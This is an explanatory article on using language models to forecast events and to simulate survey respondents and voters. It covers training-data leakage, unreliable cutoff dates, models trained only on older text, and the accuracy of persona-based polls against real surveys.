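Backtests also overstate a model's accuracy because, for a date within its training data, the model has read about the policies, wars and shortages of the time as well as the outcomes. GPT-4 Turbo made its live forecasts without internet access, using background that was a year or more out of date, while the Cleveland Fed's model had current data. Some of the decline in accuracy is therefore due to missing news, which a search tool might supply. When Alam and colleagues added search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily improve.

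### Unreliable cutoff dates

Using only events after the cutoff is safer than simulated ignorance, but it requires knowing the correct cutoff date. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with knowledge up to April 2023, and its documentation later gave December 2023. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the first stage of training, and feedback that developers collect afterwards can contain newer facts.

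A model's statements about its own cutoff are no more reliable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, normally responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues used one sentence in the system prompt to state that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly responded that the two had met on 15 November. They cannot be sure that this was leaked knowledge from after the official cutoff, because newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October and the date could have been a guess.

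The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, provided its weights have not changed since release and nobody has added newer facts to the system prompt. Lu's study relied on stated cutoffs and left almost no gap after the latest one. A gap of a few months would give more protection but leave fewer questions to use.

### Live tests and models trained on old text

Forecasting only unresolved questions avoids the need to forget. Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench do this, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does so for economic figures before their official release. The answer does not yet exist, so it cannot be in the training data or search results. However, results take time, which is why researchers turned to backtesting. One year also provides only 12 monthly inflation figures, and a single shock can affect all of them.

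The other approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours of Nvidia chip time to train. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents models that are also trained on dated text to follow instructions, including one whose text stops at 1999. The 1999 model leaves more than two decades of later events to test on, but its developers acknowledge that it performs worse than modern models.

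Such models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a leading model can forecast. They are more useful for measuring leakage, which can be done by comparing them with ordinary models of about the same size. The amount of leakage found depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used date-limited models to predict the next day's share returns from news. A trading strategy based on them earned about as much for its risk as one based on state-of-the-art models, which suggests that leakage had little effect there. A one-day return is small, noisy and rarely discussed afterwards, so a model has less to memorise about it than about an election or a year of high inflation.

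The largest model of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Talkie makes the sort of mistakes a well-informed person of 1930 might make, without being told to forget anything.

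### Speaking as someone who does not know

A modern model playing the role of someone from 1930 could give the same answers as talkie, but only talkie's answers would show what a forecaster can infer from the evidence available in 1930.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues make this argument formally. If a model has seen the outcome, a good forecast may come from skill or from memory. A bad forecast is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the information or may be imitating a person who would have been wrong. Suppose a model has learned the answer to every question but always gives the true outcome a probability of 55%. Its Brier score would be about 0.20, much like GPT-5.1's score on questions whose answers it could not have seen, even though every estimate depended on the answer. So closing 91% of the gap on business questions does not prove that the models had stopped using the outcomes they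 had learned.

The simulator theory helps explain why the role works better for words than for probabilities. A prompt dated January 2023 makes the speaker unlikely to mention later events, because people writing then could not mention them. But the speaker's probabilities still come from a network that has learned the outcome. Even a perfect performance would reproduce what people expected at the time, which the model may have learned from their published forecasts. That could be useful to a historian, but it would not measure the model's own forecasting ability.

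Hindsight can also affect tasks that do not look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A reader at the time might have called it optimistic, while a model trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might label it negative.

Researchers could use the talkie project to measure how much knowledge a model keeps when a prompt gives it a role. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Researchers could give both models the opening of a newspaper dated December 1930 and compare the probabilities they assign to events of the following decade. They would also need to ask about events after the twin's training data ends, to check whether one model is better at forecasting in general. If the twin did better only on the 1930s, the date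 in the prompt would have changed its style without removing its knowledge of what happened.

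## Predicting how groups of people will answer

A role is optional in most forecasting prompts, but some researchers base their whole method on it. They describe a person in the prompt, have the model answer a survey question as that person, repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions, and add up the answers to predict a poll or a vote. In recent tests, this method predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low answers and which groups would differ, but it was much less reliable at predicting the percentages. Post-trained models often predict the percentages more accurately when the prompt simply asks for an estimate.

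### Simulated respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues named the method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 first-person backstories of participants in a US election survey and had it predict each person's vote. They argued that a language model contains many biases rather than one, so a suitable description can bring out the attitudes of a particular group. In the mixture formula, the backstory narrows down the source z, and the researcher decides how many backstories of each kind to include.

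GPT-3's predictions matched the participants' actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The surveys covered 2012 to 2020, so GPT-3's training data probably included information about some of the elections. A backstory that mentions a person's party also largely reveals how they voted.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared whole distributions of answers instead of individual votes. The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from public opinion polls and used it to compare models with 60 US demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers, even when the prompt steered a model towards the group it was being compared with. The groups that models represented poorly included people over 65 and widowed people. Both studies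 can be right, because a model can predict most individual votes and still misjudge how opinion divides on other questions.

### More detail, more Democratic votes

A census gives a person's age and sex but not their hopes or hobbies, so some researchers have a language model fill in the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the results, using four kinds of persona, each with more model-written content than the one before.

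| Persona | Content |
|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data |
| Objective | Adds details such as income, education and occupation, which the model picks from fixed lists |
| Subjective | Adds details such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, in the model's own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form description that the model writes from the census details |

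Li and colleagues used six open models to generate about a million personas, which differed in how much of their content a model had written. They then simulated elections with 1,000 personas of each kind per state. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. Each increase in model-written content moved the vote towards the Democrats, until they won all 50 states, 31 of which Donald Trump actually won.

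The simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although the model's training data presumably covered those elections. Having one model write the personas and another cast the votes did not remove the bias, and prompts that encouraged neutrality made little difference. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead. The drift also appeared outside politics. More detailed personas were more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

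Li and colleagues suspect that the tone of the descriptions affected the votes. In a sentiment analysis, the more detailed personas scored as more positive and more subjective. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in the descriptions, and words about hardship were largely missing. Li and colleagues did not test whether adding hardship to the descriptions changed the votes, so this is only a correlation.

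Part of the drift may have a simpler cause, which is that the model invents the wrong mix of people. In the mixture formula, the invented details take the place of the source z, so the model decides both how common each set of details is and how people with those details vote. Suppose 40% of the people who fit some census profile are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party. If the model makes 60% of its characters with that profile Democrats, the simulated vote will be 60% Democratic instead of 40%. Making the characters vote more realistically would not correct this error, because each one already votes exactly as such a person would.

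Details from real people avoid this problem, but they do not guarantee better results. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, adding voter turnout and an attitude question to the personas and switching to GPT-5 did not reliably improve accuracy. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points.

### When everyone gives the typical answer

Even with the right mix of personas, the totals will be wrong if each persona always gives the most typical answer for its group. Suppose a survey covers two groups of equal size. In group A, 60% would answer yes and 40% no. In group B, 45% would answer yes and 55% no.

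| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Everyone, yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Simulated people who give the typical answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Group A is split 60 to 40 but appears unanimous in the simulated poll, and a 15-point difference between the groups becomes a 100-point one. The overall figure is off by only 2.5 points because the errors in the two groups nearly cancel out. A simulated poll can therefore have an accurate total even when its figures for each group are badly wrong.

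Researchers often measure such errors by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For group A, this distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Guessing an equal split would score 0.1, which is much better.

Real simulations show a milder form of this pattern. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tested simulated respondents against the center's own polls. The simulations estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

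The opposite error also occurs. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) found that a model's predictions for every party group were too close to an even split. The error was again smaller overall (6.6 points) than within the groups (10.4 to 13.8 points).

A model that drew its answers at random in the right proportions would avoid the typical-answer problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs. Raising the temperature would not help much. For some targets, the raw scores of the top two options differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split takes a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2.

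The same happened with survey questions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas with six attributes, including age, income and party, and repeated some questions 50 times. In 57% of persona-question pairs, the answer never changed. Each persona has to stand for all the people who share its six attributes, many of whom disagree with one another, so its answers should vary. Unchanging answers would be reasonable if the persona stood for one particular person, since most people do not change their minds from minute to minute.

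### Asking for the percentages

A researcher who needs only the totals can have the model estimate how a group would answer, without simulating individual characters. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways to get a distribution from a model: reading the next-token probabilities of the answer options, having the model write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and having it state the percentages. The questions came from OpinionQA, international surveys, and a new survey of which books people would like to read. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

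| Model | Next-token probabilities | Thirty simulated answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

The next-token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would score 0.363. Earlier work, including that of Santurkar and colleagues, relied on those probabilities and may have underestimated how well models can predict a group's answers. Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. Part of their advantage over the 30 answers comes from the small sample, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss by 0.115 on average.

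All three methods framed the prompt by naming the group, and some prompts also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. These examples helped most models. Given only the group's name, the models tended towards stereotypes. On average, simulated Democrats answered that they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

Stated percentages are still only estimates. On two of the three sets of questions, people guessing how others would answer scored 0.250 and GPT-4 scored 0.204. As Meister and colleagues point out, few social scientists would replace a survey with people's guesses about one another.

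Jang and colleagues compared stated percentages with the full silicon-sampling method on 100 OpinionQA questions. Adding up the answers of 100 personas gave a distance of 0.46, while a single request for the percentages gave 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help. Varying the wording and the order of the options across personas reduced the distance to 0.36 by making the answers less uniform.

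Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. When a prompt specified the proportions, the answers from the base version of OLMo 2 were an average distance of 0.24 from them. That distance rose with every stage of post-training, to a final 0.44. The base models were also unreliable, but they were better at giving varied answers, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's range of styles.

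However, Pew published the OpinionQA results before OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The model may have memorized some of the percentages, and asking for percentages is the easiest way to elicit them. We can only measure how well either method predicts by testing it on new surveys.

### Surveys and elections with unknown results

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, including each person's answers to 258 questions. The model then took the role of each person and answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The researchers registered these predictions in July 2026, before the 2026 survey took place, and then compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents who took it.

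The table shows how closely the model's ranking of the questions matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the match between two random halves of the human sample, which indicates how much of the human ranking is noise.

| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
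| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 data reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer, so the model added something beyond them. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but the match rose to 0.80 without them, so memory is an unlikely explanation. The employment result is less certain because the survey reached only 51 unemployed people, and the result was not significant until the researchers corrected an error in how their program read the model's answers.

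The predicted percentages were much less accurate than the rankings, and the distribution of simulated answers differed detectably from that of human answers on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked somewhere a few times a week, compared with 16% in the survey. Bafna and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose survey questions, not to replace the survey.

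Elections are a harder test because the percentages decide the result. For its Senate forecasts, Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states from a statistical model of the population. It then had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each party. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 elections and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

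| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The square of the typical error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance around it, so removing the lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from a smaller overall lean. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it used a capable model and its simulated voters did not do disastrously. Pollsters differ from one another by more than the simulated voters differed from the polls. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that in six close Senate races, the average error of the final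 polls ranged from 2.10 points for *The New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson.

Verasight's forecasts leaned Republican, while the personas in the study by Li and colleagues leaned Democratic. Unlike Li and colleagues, Verasight took its personas from population data that it had adjusted to match the 2024 election, which may have tied them too closely to that year's vote. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose past voting is least useful for predicting their next vote.

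*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) also found a shift towards the Democrats when personas had invented biographies. It simulated the 2026 House elections, comparing personas that had only demographic details with personas that also had biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news. The shift was in the right direction, but the simulated lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The news could account for some of the shift, since personas who received it gave the Democrats a larger lead, though this difference was very uncertain.

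### Where the method has worked best

Some of the strongest results come from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a reaction to a product in its own words, and a program converts the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability people show when they answer the same survey twice. The ratings were also realistically spread out, perhaps because the model never had to choose a number.

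Detailed information about real people seems to help too. Bafna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and others in which models given long interviews with people predicted their survey answers almost as accurately as the people repeated those answers two weeks later. They also cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and others, in which models predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments but overestimated their absolute size.

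These successes mostly involve rankings, directions or well-documented individuals. A company choosing between two toothpastes only needs to know which one people prefer, so an error that shifts both ratings equally would not change its decision. A similar error would matter to a campaign that needs to know whether it has 49% or 51% of the vote.

### Playing a person and knowing about people

The theory that models play roles predicts that describing the speaker will move the answers towards those of similar people, and it often does. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes one set of European survey questions where naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

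But a model that had only learned facts about groups could produce the same shift. It might know that city residents are less satisfied with local businesses without simulating anyone's experience of a shop. The model does better when it states percentages for a group than when it answers as the group's members, which supports this explanation. So accurate totals are evidence that a model knows about people, but only weak evidence that it can simulate them.

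The errors fit the theory better than the successes do. A novelist who mentions a character's party usually does so because it matters to the story. A stereotyped answer may therefore be a good prediction of what a fictional Democrat would say but a poor prediction of what a real one would tell a pollster. Simulated people also know too much. In the Baltimore study, the model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the Homeland neighborhood, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. Models that are supposed to forget recent events make a similar error by giving a character knowledge the character should not have.

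Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same 258 answers from each Baltimore resident under two prompts. One would tell the model to answer each new question many times as that resident. The other would ask for the probability that the resident would choose each option. If the second prompt predicted answers to the next survey at least as well as the first, role-play would be unnecessary. If the first did better, role-play would have drawn on knowledge that the model could not state directly.
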